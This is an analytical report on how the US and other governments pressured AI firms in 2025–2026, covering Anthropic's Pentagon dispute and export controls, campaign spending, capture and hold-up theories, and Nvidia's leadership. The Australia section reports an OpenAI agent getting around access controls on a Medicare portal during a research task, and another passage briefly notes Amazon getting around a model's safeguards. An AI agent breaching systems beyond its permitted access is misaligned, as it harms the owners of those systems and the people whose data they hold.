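By taking the business that Anthropic had refused, OpenAI gained a customer that may never pay it much. Claude's downloads rose after the rupture, and ChatGPT faced a backlash from users who disliked the deal. It is hard to tell how much this hurt OpenAI. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* mentions reports that OpenAI had missed some internal targets for revenue and users, but a stronger rival product could explain that as well as a boycott. By November investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion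 in record-breaking IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The deal also gave OpenAI little protection from the government, since officials restricted its Sol model four months after it.

Sometimes a firm can safely comply with an order only by doing more than it requires. Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it shut off access for everyone. The shutdown also gave American businesses and security experts a reason to complain to Washington. They might not have had one if only foreigners had lost access, though nobody has shown that Anthropic intended this.

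Early access seems to shorten delays more than it prevents them. OpenAI still waited 13 days, and Anthropic, which had also told officials about Fable in advance, lost the model for 19 days. Two cases are too few to establish much, especially since Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

A private call takes little effort and can change policy quickly, but the caller doesn't control what officials do next. Amazon's Andy Jassy raised concerns in June about every frontier model, but officials acted only against Anthropic. Amazon holds shares in Anthropic and expects $110 billion from it in cloud contracts, so it had little commercial reason to want Anthropic's models offline.

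Firms that ask for regulation usually have a particular version in mind. OpenAI's policy paper asked for mandatory federal testing, which Congress has not enacted. Anthropic had more success in California, but Lansing points out that it chose carefully which bills to support (*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, 2026). In July 2024 Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a stricter safety bill that the governor later vetoed, and it went on to endorse the weaker SB 53. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a company might oppose a strict bill because it is badly drafted. But it suggests that a developer's support for regulation is hard to interpret without knowing which bill it supports.

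### What the pressure cost Anthropic

In March, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon-related work alone was at risk. The company's estimate of billions in total losses also took into account "how likely any given customer is to take a maximal reading" of the government's measures, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

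Most of the predicted damage therefore came from customers' caution. A bank with one small defence contract might stop using Claude entirely because its lawyers couldn't rule out Hegseth's claim that military contractors must end all business with Anthropic. Three deals fell through and other potential partners delayed talks, according to PPC Land's summary of Lin's findings. Microsoft's lawyers concluded from the formal designation that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence (Fortune, 2026). A company with fewer lawyers might find it cheaper to switch models than to work out what the designation covers.

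Rao feared that the harm would be "almost impossible to reverse", and experts told the Daily Journal that a court victory might not repair it. Anthropic's annualised revenue nevertheless grew from about $47 billion in May to $81 billion on 31 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Mint, citing the prospectus, reports that government agencies provide less than 1% of the company's annual revenue.

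In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. News reports give different totals because some leave out a private sale at the same price:

- The public bought about 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion.
- Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were to buy another $26 billion of shares privately, which brings the total to $107.3 billion.
- The seven founders sold more than 23 million of the public shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). About $2 billion of the total was therefore theirs, and Anthropic itself raised about $105 billion before fees.
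- At $83 a share the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar claims on future shares.

These figures don't show that the pressure was harmless, partly because Lin's injunction had suspended the broadest measures. Anthropic was also short of computing power, according to Particle News. A company that can't meet demand can lose a customer and sell the same capacity to another without losing revenue.

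Anthropic's revenue also changes for reasons unrelated to government action. Growth slowed to about 45% over the three months of the third quarter, which thezvi attributes mainly to stronger rival models and possibly to a seasonal dip. If a competitor's strong release can shift sales by billions of dollars, nobody could isolate the effect of a few lost contracts from Anthropic's total revenue.

Some costs don't appear in revenue at first. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Foreign customers also worry about depending on American systems. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty and is chief technology officer at the consultancy Accenture, told Fortune (2026) that the June shutdown exposed a dependence that many executives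 had been "very reluctant" to acknowledge. If a European company starts building its next product on a competitor's model, the effect on Anthropic's sales will appear only in a year or two.

Better evidence would come from comparing how Claude use changed after February at companies with Pentagon contracts and at similar companies without them. Any larger drop among the Pentagon contractors would be a fair estimate of the harm. Anthropic has the data to make this comparison but has not published one.

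### Capture and hold-up

There are two opposing theories about who has more leverage. According to the capture theory, the industry controls the officials who are supposed to oversee it. Its executives finance campaigns, its former staff fill government posts, and the president takes its calls. Economists usually apply the word "capture" to a regulatory agency, but an industry could also capture a White House.

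The hold-up theory takes its name from the economics of contracts. A company spends heavily on something it can't easily move or resell, and a party whose cooperation it needs then demands better terms. Frontier AI firms fit this description well. Anthropic has committed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under deals it can't cancel, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, whether or not the government lets it sell its latest model. Firms also need permits for data centres, licences for chips, and federal contracts. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune in June that investors should have expected intervention in a technology this powerful.

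| | If capture is right | If hold-up is right |
|---|---|---|
| Who does well | Donors and firms with friends in office | Firms that have recently given officials what they want |
| What firms concede | Little | More when they depend more on the government |
| What general rules look like | Weak, or friendly to the largest firms | Vague enough for officials to bargain case by case |
| How executives behave | They criticise policy freely | They avoid public criticism |

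Each theory can be true of different decisions, and some evidence fits both. For example, a firm that donates to a president's allies may be buying influence or paying for protection. The most useful cases for telling the theories apart are those in which a well-connected firm loses or a poorly connected firm gets what it wants.

### What campaign money bought

The industry's largest campaign network, Leading the Future, wants a single, lenient federal policy on AI. Its donors include Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Public First, which wants stricter oversight, gets part of its money from Anthropic and Amodei.

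NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results soon after the vote, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Notable win | Defeat of Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a House primary | Election of Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado |
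| Notable loss | Senator Darline Graham, Republican of South Carolina | Bores |

Leading the Future has the higher success rate, 85% compared with 59%, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Graham lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. The Bores primary also makes it hard to claim that money decides such contests, since Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

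The national swing to the Democrats makes the November results even harder to interpret. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, thinks Leading the Future mainly hoped to frighten legislators out of proposing AI rules. That effect would be hard to detect, because nobody counts the bills that legislators decide not to write. But members of both parties introduced or published strict AI bills in 2026, so any deterrent effect was incomplete.

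These funds are also only indirect evidence of whether firms have captured the executive, because they spend on congressional races. Wealthy individuals have more direct ways to please a president. Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that the Brockmans gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. NDTV Profit reports that Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election.

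OpenAI's experience suggests that donations don't reliably buy good treatment. OpenAI's Brockman was already one of the industry's best-known donors when the White House asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6. In September he backed out of giving Leading the Future's network another $25 million. Musk's xAI has faced no known restriction on a release, which fits the capture theory better. But officials said in June that no other model on the market exceeded the level Mythos had set, so they may have had no reason to restrict xAI. A fair test would need a Grok model as good at hacking as the ones officials held back.

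Anthropic's treatment is weaker evidence for the capture theory than it first appears. The company financed the president's opponents on AI policy and suffered more than any other developer, but its dispute with the Pentagon began separately, over contract terms. The Commerce Department also lifted its June controls while Anthropic was still backing candidates whom the White House's allies opposed.

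### Advisers and divided departments

People move easily between the AI industry and Trump's government. Sacks came from venture capital, and Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, was a managing partner at Andreessen's investment firm. Dean Ball moved the other way, later joining OpenAI.

These ties help to explain why the administration began by removing rules, but they are weaker evidence that particular companies control it. A president who already wants light-touch policy will hire people who agree with him, and many of those people work in technology. Stronger evidence would be an official who favours his associates over their competitors. Sacks doesn't fit that description well because, although he blamed Amodei for the June shutdown, he criticised the restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI.

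The departments have also wanted different things. The Treasury and the Commerce Department dealt with the dangers of Anthropic's models, while Hegseth's Pentagon objected to the company's terms. Even the Pentagon was divided, since its National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos. Civilian agencies kept buying Claude.

Both theories treat the executive as a single party that can be bought or make a bargain. In practice, a firm may settle with one department and remain in trouble with another. Lutnick said in September that the administration trusted Anthropic again, and that same month government lawyers won a ruling that kept the company out of Pentagon work. These divisions make it harder for firms to settle with the government as a whole, but they also give firms allies inside it. Sacks's call to Trump in May is the clearest example of how much one ally can do.

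### Whether executives are afraid

Much of the evidence that firms fear retaliation comes from anonymous sources. Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence because the company can face legal claims if it misleads investors. In October the company warned that its positions on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It mentioned investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in contracts and visa decisions, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

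In such documents, companies tend to list every danger they can think of, because a warning protects them if something later goes wrong. SpaceX also told investors that its business depended on good relations with federal agencies. Anthropic went further and warned that officials might enforce rules against it but not against competitors in a similar position. It could also cite two actions already taken, its exclusion by the Pentagon and the June export controls.

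Anthropic still speaks out, and it told investors that it expects to keep doing so and to keep backing political groups. When its shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei promised not to bend to "either business nor political pressure". Other firms may be more cautious because they have more to lose. Nvidia needs licences for its sales to China, for example, and Google has a large federal business. If they stay silent, outsiders cannot tell whether they are afraid or content with the policy. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6, then publicly objected to them while still complying.

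### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2026 Nvidia's board changed its mind about its chief executive after hearing from the government. Jensen Huang's departure became public on 12 November, after news reports about his personal relationships. One was reportedly with a Chinese businesswoman whom some US intelligence officials suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Beijing rejected the allegation, and others have questioned the officials' assessment. Nothing made public shows that Huang knowingly helped a foreign intelligence service.

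IBTimes UK's *'I Made the Deal'* reports that the board reversed itself within a week. On 17 November its chair, Harvey Jones, indicated that Huang would not return. On 23 November the directors unanimously reinstated him, citing "input from senior levels of the United States government", while an independent committee kept looking into the reports. Trump told CNBC that he had "made the deal" and said the directors had first wanted assurances about national security.

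Supporters of the capture theory could argue that Huang's access to the president helped him get his job back. He had spent years cultivating politicians, and lawmakers from both parties objected to his return. The hold-up theory better explains why the directors wanted the government's assurance. Nvidia can't sell its advanced chips in China without a licence, so officials might later have punished the company if its board had brought back a suspected security risk against their wishes.

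Shareholders clearly wanted Huang back, which gave the directors a reason to reinstate him that had nothing to do with Trump. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% on the day he returned, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026), and shares in companies that rely on its chips rose too. Trump may have claimed credit for a decision the board was already close to making. The board's messages with the White House between 17 and 23 November would show how much his intervention mattered.

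What happens next may help show which theory fits better. Looser limits on chip exports, with nothing from Nvidia in return, would suggest that Huang has captured the president. If Nvidia hands over the kind of public stake that Trump was privately discussing by December, the episode will look more like hold-up, with Trump demanding something in return for a favour.

Huang was also easier to remove and reinstate than some of his peers. He owns about 3.6% of Nvidia and has no special voting shares, whereas Mark Zuckerberg and Musk effectively control their companies. At Anthropic, thezvi notes, the founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. A president could not change Anthropic's leadership by winning over outside shareholders.

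### Which theory fits which case

| Episode | Better fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chip sales to China, from 2025 | Both | Nvidia got permission to sell, and the government demanded a share of the money |
| Pentagon contract dispute, February 2026 | Hold-up that failed | Anthropic depended on the Pentagon for very little revenue and refused its terms |
| Cancelled order on model reviews, May 2026 | Capture | Objections from an industry ally stopped a general policy overnight |
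| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Hold-up | Anthropic made lasting commitments to get its main products back |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Hold-up | A firm with a major Republican donor as president still had to wait |
| Huang's return, November 2026 | Unclear | His access, Nvidia's need for licences and the share price all point the same way |

The industry has done best when Trump was deciding on a general policy. Firms can then argue their case together, officials have no deadline, and the president loses little by dropping a draft. The government has been strongest when one company had a finished product to sell. That company loses money every day its release is delayed, and it can't count on competitors to delay theirs.

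Anthropic's two disputes are the best test of the hold-up theory because they involve the same company, the same president and the same year. Anthropic refused to drop two use restrictions even to keep a small Pentagon contract. Four months later it accepted early government access, incident reporting and donated computing power so that it could sell Fable again. Principle explains part of the difference, since its executives cared more about the two restrictions than about who tests a model first. But the company also could not afford to lose all its other customers, as it had been willing to lose the Pentagon.

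The share offering may both strengthen and weaken Anthropic's leverage. The company now has enough cash to survive a much longer shutdown than the one in June. But it also has public shareholders, who can sell within minutes of a hostile post by the president, and employees whose pay depends partly on the share price.

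## How other governments act on AI firms

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company's headquarters and executives were under US jurisdiction. Few other governments are in that position. China hosts several developers close to the frontier, while Britain, Canada and Australia deal mostly with American firms. All four have put pressure on individual companies, but they differ greatly in what they can make a firm do.

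### China: published rules and private instructions

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public on the mainland. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Research that never reaches the public is exempt. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, officials can suspend its service.

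The measures don't explicitly require filing before release, but in practice the process can delay a launch. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, noted that testing requirements initially delayed some models and pushed some companies away from generative AI, according to Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed the national filing by the end of 2025. Regulators added 48 in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert counts another 72 in March and April.

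Officials in Beijing say they have cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is much longer than the 13 days OpenAI waited in June, although a Chinese company knows beforehand that it will have to file. The rule also controls content by requiring providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values". For people who want published rules in America, the Chinese rule shows that a published rule can still be a bad one.

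Beijing's instructions about chips look much more like jawboning. In September 2025 the cyberspace regulator told Alibaba and others to cancel orders for Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). A Foreign Ministry spokesman would not confirm this, according to Chinascope.

The reported instructions on the more powerful H200 changed repeatedly in January 2026. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) describes a temporary freeze, followed by advice to buy the chips only when "necessary", a word officials left undefined. Later that month, regulators told Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance that they could prepare orders, and planned to encourage them to buy some Chinese chips too, according to NDTV Profit's *China Tells Alibaba, Tech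 Firms To Ready Nvidia H200 Orders*. In July Beijing was again reportedly about to allow limited purchases, wrote Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*

These accounts rely on anonymous sources, but some of the effects are on the record. *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who blamed "China's own limits on US imports" as well as American controls. Nvidia confirmed in November that its H200 shipments had stopped, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Alibaba and ByteDance had reportedly wanted more than 200,000 each.

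### A cancelled takeover and limits on travel

China has also blocked an American frontier firm's purchase of a company registered outside China. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was acquiring Manus, a Singapore-based start-up with Chinese roots that makes an AI agent. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reported the decision in one sentence. The commission gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta said it had complied fully with the law.

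The order came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. The law firm O'Melveny infers that officials relied mainly on the review measures, and notes that they referred to the Manus "project" instead of a legal entity, apparently to disregard the Singapore registration. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under those measures.

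China also had practical leverage over Manus because two of its founders were in the country and had been unable to leave since March, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. In August, Manus announced that it was separating from Meta and told some users that it would delete data created since the takeover, as China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reports. By September, its original founders were running it again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

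Whether Beijing restricts foreign investment in AI firms more generally is less clear. Bloomberg reported in April that regulators planned to bar leading AI firms from taking American capital without approval. An NDRC spokesman replied that the commission had "never required" technology firms to refuse foreign investment, according to Deng in *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’ to foreign tech*. The two statements could both be true, since regulators could require firms to seek approval for foreign investment without requiring them to refuse it.

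The evidence on staff travel is weaker still. Insiders said in 2025 that DeepSeek employees who worked on models had to hand over their passports, but The Decoder could not establish whether the company or the state had imposed the rule (*Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*). In May 2026 Bloomberg reported official travel restrictions at private firms including Alibaba, according to Nusca (2026) in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*. Bloomberg's anonymous sources did not say how many people the restrictions covered, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek responded to requests for comment.

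Published investment regulations in force since 1 July restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. This shows that officials are concerned about expertise leaving the country, but it doesn't prove that they are holding individual researchers' passports.

### China's own export controls and its promised AI law

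In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict transfers of the core technology of models trained on "important data" if the models have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or rank among the world's top ten. Open-source technology would be exempt. A temporary requirement to register such exports took effect on 16 October and also covers deals already under way.

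China's draft is narrower in one respect than the June order against Anthropic. Foreign customers could keep using a restricted Chinese model through a website or app because the Commerce Ministry would not count that as an export, whereas the US Commerce Department required a licence for such use. A Chinese company that installed the model on servers abroad would be exporting it, though it might get an automatic licence if it owned the servers.

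China still has no general AI law. Officials have promised faster AI legislation three times in about six months, but this is not strong evidence that a law is close. A vice minister of justice made the promise in May, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The NDRC's spokesman repeated it in July, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a Chinese industry bulletin. On 3 November, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng said the agency was speeding up legislation covering a model's whole life cycle. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, but would get transition periods, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*.

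China is moving faster on rules for AI agents. Officials issued a policy in May that asks developers to detect and block improper behaviour by agents, and have since begun drafting a mandatory national standard, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

### Britain, the European Union and Canada

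Britain has relied mainly on cooperation. It signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. They cover subjects such as public services and safety research, and are not legally binding. The AI Security Institute's testing of models was also voluntary, as it had no statutory power to demand them. Like CAISI's similar work, this has the weakness that a developer can withdraw.

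Britain had strong legal powers to act when users of the social network X had xAI's Grok produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. On 12 January 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act 2023, which lets it fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block a service. Within days, X announced limits on editing pictures of real people. Ministers had demanded action, but Ofcom is independent of them and was applying a statute, so the case is closer to ordinary law enforcement than to informal pressure from the White House. X also faced public anger and pressure from other countries, so it is hard to say how much Ofcom achieved alone.

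The European Union relies more on general law. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers of the most capable models must also assess risks and report incidents. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying separate duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, until as late as December 2027. That delay would help frontier developers less than companies selling recruitment software. Other parts of the act stayed on schedule, and new transparency requirements took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Chinese industry bulletin.

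France also acts as a customer. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement giving the military and associated agencies access to models from Mistral, a French developer, on infrastructure under French control. Hegseth wanted to stop a vendor from limiting military uses, whereas France was more concerned about depending on a foreign vendor. Buying from Mistral reduces that dependence, provided its models are good enough for the work.

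Canada's dispute with OpenAI followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier but had not told the police. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, summoned company representatives to Ottawa. OpenAI then promised to change its criteria for referring users to the police and to set up a direct contact with Canadian officers. Without a new law, Solomon obtained the general change he demanded in how OpenAI handles threats, but its competitors made no such promise in response to his summons. A referral rule also affects the privacy of users who never planned to hurt anyone.

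### Australia and the Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got around access controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

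Australia had little law to apply when an OpenAI agent breached its Medicare portal. "Currently, we have no federal oversight of AI models," Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). Government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach with Sam Altman and set up a task force. In October, OpenAI's Jason Kwon apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new safeguards, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

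The Australian government later accepted all the recommendations of its review. Companies would have to report misbehaving models and cyber incidents immediately, and a new regulator could evaluate models and impose penalties, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI do vládního*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already told parliament that they would welcome a reporting duty, so the penalties and evaluations will be a better test of Australia's power than the reporting duty. In September, ministers hoped to introduce a bill by the end of 2026, but they now plan to do so in 2027.

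A reporting duty would solve only part of the problem, because officials also need someone ready to act on a report when it arrives. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, complained that OpenAI's report was late, incomplete and sent to the wrong place. But emails and texts also revealed delays in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

### What a government can do about a firm abroad

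A government can threaten to shut a foreign company out of its market. China's 2023 measures let officials block foreign AI services that break Chinese rules, and Ofcom can ask a British court to do something similar. The threat is more credible in China because it has strong domestic models to replace the foreign ones. A ban in Australia would mainly take useful tools away from its own citizens.

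A government can also withhold something the company wants locally. OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships in large Australian data-centre projects that still needed government clearance when news of the breach came out, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Australia had also refused to exempt AI training from copyright law, which leaves the companies to negotiate with local rights holders. Both give Australia leverage, but they may provoke the US government, which has already attacked Australian social media rules as "censorship".

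Smaller countries can act together. On 21 September, Australia joined more than 20 other countries in supporting a call, started by the leaders of Finland and Norway, for control of frontier models. The call created no shared reporting rule, but a developer would find such a rule harder to ignore than one from Australia alone.

### Foreign users and the June export controls

None of these instruments would have helped a foreign customer on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. Because Anthropic switched them off for everyone, a hospital in Britain and one in Ohio both lost Fable until 1 July. The Ohio hospital could complain to its own government, while the British one depended on a licence from US officials who were not accountable to it. Friendly countries got no general exemption.

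A country that wants to escape the dependence that Marc Warner of Faculty described can support a local developer, as France does, or run downloadable models on its own computers. The US government can't switch off a downloaded copy. But the best of these models are Chinese, and Beijing's draft controls suggest that it also wants a say over what leaves the country. Most buyers would still need American-designed chips. Keeping a second model ready for essential work costs less than full independence, and would have got a hospital through a 19-day interruption.

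### The cases side by side

| Country | Instrument | Firm | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Security assessment and filing | Providers of public generative AI services | Interim Measures of 2023 | 868 services filed by April 2026 |
| China | Private guidance on chips | Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others; indirectly Nvidia | None published | Reportedly limited purchases; Nvidia stopped shipping H200s |
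| China | Ban on a takeover | Meta and Manus | Foreign investment security review | The companies separated |
| China | Reported limits on staff travel | DeepSeek, Alibaba and others | Unclear | Scope unknown |
| United Kingdom | Cooperation agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | None needed | Voluntary testing and joint work |
| United Kingdom | Investigation by a regulator | X, over xAI's Grok | Online Safety Act 2023 | X limited image editing |
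| European Union | General duties, some with proposed delays | Developers of general-purpose models | AI Act | Model duties began in August 2025 |
| France | Procurement | Mistral | Framework agreement | Military access to a domestic supplier's models |
| Canada | Ministerial summons | OpenAI | No AI-specific duty to report threats | OpenAI promised new rules on police referrals |
| Australia | Inquiry and planned legislation | OpenAI | No federal law on AI models yet | Apology, new safeguards and a plan for a regulator |

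The United States and China both combine public rules with private instructions, and both have invoked national security against a single deal or product. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's reasons in two courts, while the NDRC announced its decision on Manus without giving reasons. The American campaign against Anthropic is still unusual among these cases because the government tried to cut off a leading domestic developer from much of its business after a dispute over contract terms. The Canadian and Australian governments were responding to deaths and a break-in, and neither tried to stop OpenAI from doing business in its country.

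This comparison probably understates pressure applied in private, especially in China, where companies have little reason to publicise instructions they have obeyed. Canada and Australia each supply only one major episode, so they show more about how ministers react to a scandal than about how they routinely treat AI firms. The largest gap in the evidence concerns Beijing's chip orders. Written instructions to Alibaba or ByteDance, with dates and quantities, would show whether Beijing was setting industry-wide policy or bargaining with each buyer.

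## Whether the expected light-touch policy lasted

The American campaign against Anthropic came from a president whom much of the AI industry had backed because he promised to leave it alone. Whether he broke that promise depends on what people expected of him in 2024 and 2025 and on what counts as intervention.

### What people expected

In July 2024 the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz decided to donate to Trump's campaign, soon after Elon Musk endorsed him. Horowitz called Trump "actually the right choice" for "little tech", the pair's name for start-ups, according to Axios' *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump* (2024). Earlier that month, in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), Andreessen and Horowitz had accused regulators of using "brute force investigations, prosecutions, intimidation, and threats" against blockchain companies and of starting to do the same to AI. They were therefore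 objecting to intimidation by officials as well as to rules. Before Trump took office, Broadband Breakfast's *The 'Little Tech Agenda' Becomes a Manifesto for Trump 2.0* recommended their essay as a better guide to his plans than anything his campaign had said.

Trump's officials made promises mainly about rules, and a government can keep such promises while still putting pressure on a company. Vice President Vance, for example, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*).

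Critics feared that the industry would escape oversight. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argued in 2025 that talk of a race with China protected AI firms from "regulatory friction". But it also predicted that the administration would want something in return, probably for companies to serve the state's interests more closely, though officials had left the terms vague.

Other writers expected the government to become much more involved with the AI laboratories. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can. He expected Washington to grow more alarmed around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration such as a model hacking critical systems by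 itself. He thought the laboratories might then merge more or less voluntarily. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that a commission that advises Congress on China had also formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes, month by month, a fictional company called OpenBrain. The Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with the company in late 2026, and OpenBrain withholds a dangerous model in January 2027. A month later someone in the government suggests nationalising the company, but advisers from the tech industry talk the president out of it. He tightens control after Chinese spies steal the model. Scott Alexander, a co-author, added in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that hacking would alarm people before bioterrorism did, and would bring "intense pressure for government to step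 in".

In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) thought a single national project was unlikely. They listed thirteen sets of policy levers, including limits on customers, limits on releases and government shareholdings. They expected officials to use these one after another as security worries grew, and to take over the companies completely only as a last resort.

### Scoring the record

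"Light touch" can mean few binding rules or few interventions in particular companies. A government can have one without the other, so the table scores them separately. A binding rule is a legal duty on every frontier developer, or on every one above a published threshold. Voluntary promises don't count, and neither do contract terms, because a company can decline the sale. A single-firm act is a decision in which officials single out a company and set terms for it. An event scores +1 if it increased intervention, −1 if it reduced it and 0 otherwise. The table omits court rulings because the executive didn't make them.

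| Date | Event | Binding rules | Single-firm acts | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | −1 | 0 | Ends the reporting duty |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan and order on "woke AI" | 0 | 0 | Instructions to agencies and terms for sellers |
| August 2025 | Trump claims 15% of Nvidia's H20 sales in China | 0 | +1 (chipmaker) | Terms set company by company |
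| 22 August 2025 | Government agrees to buy 9.9% of Intel | 0 | +1 (chipmaker) | A deal with one firm |
| 11 December 2025 | Order on state AI laws | 0 | 0 | Cancels no state law by itself |
| 27 February 2026 | Trump and Hegseth move to exclude Anthropic | 0 | +1 | Names one developer |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces testing agreements | 0 | 0 | Voluntary |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on reviewing frontier models | 0 | 0 | Voluntary |
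| 12 June 2026 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | 0 | +1 | A private letter to one developer |
| Late June 2026 | Officials ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | 0 | +1 | Terms for one launch |
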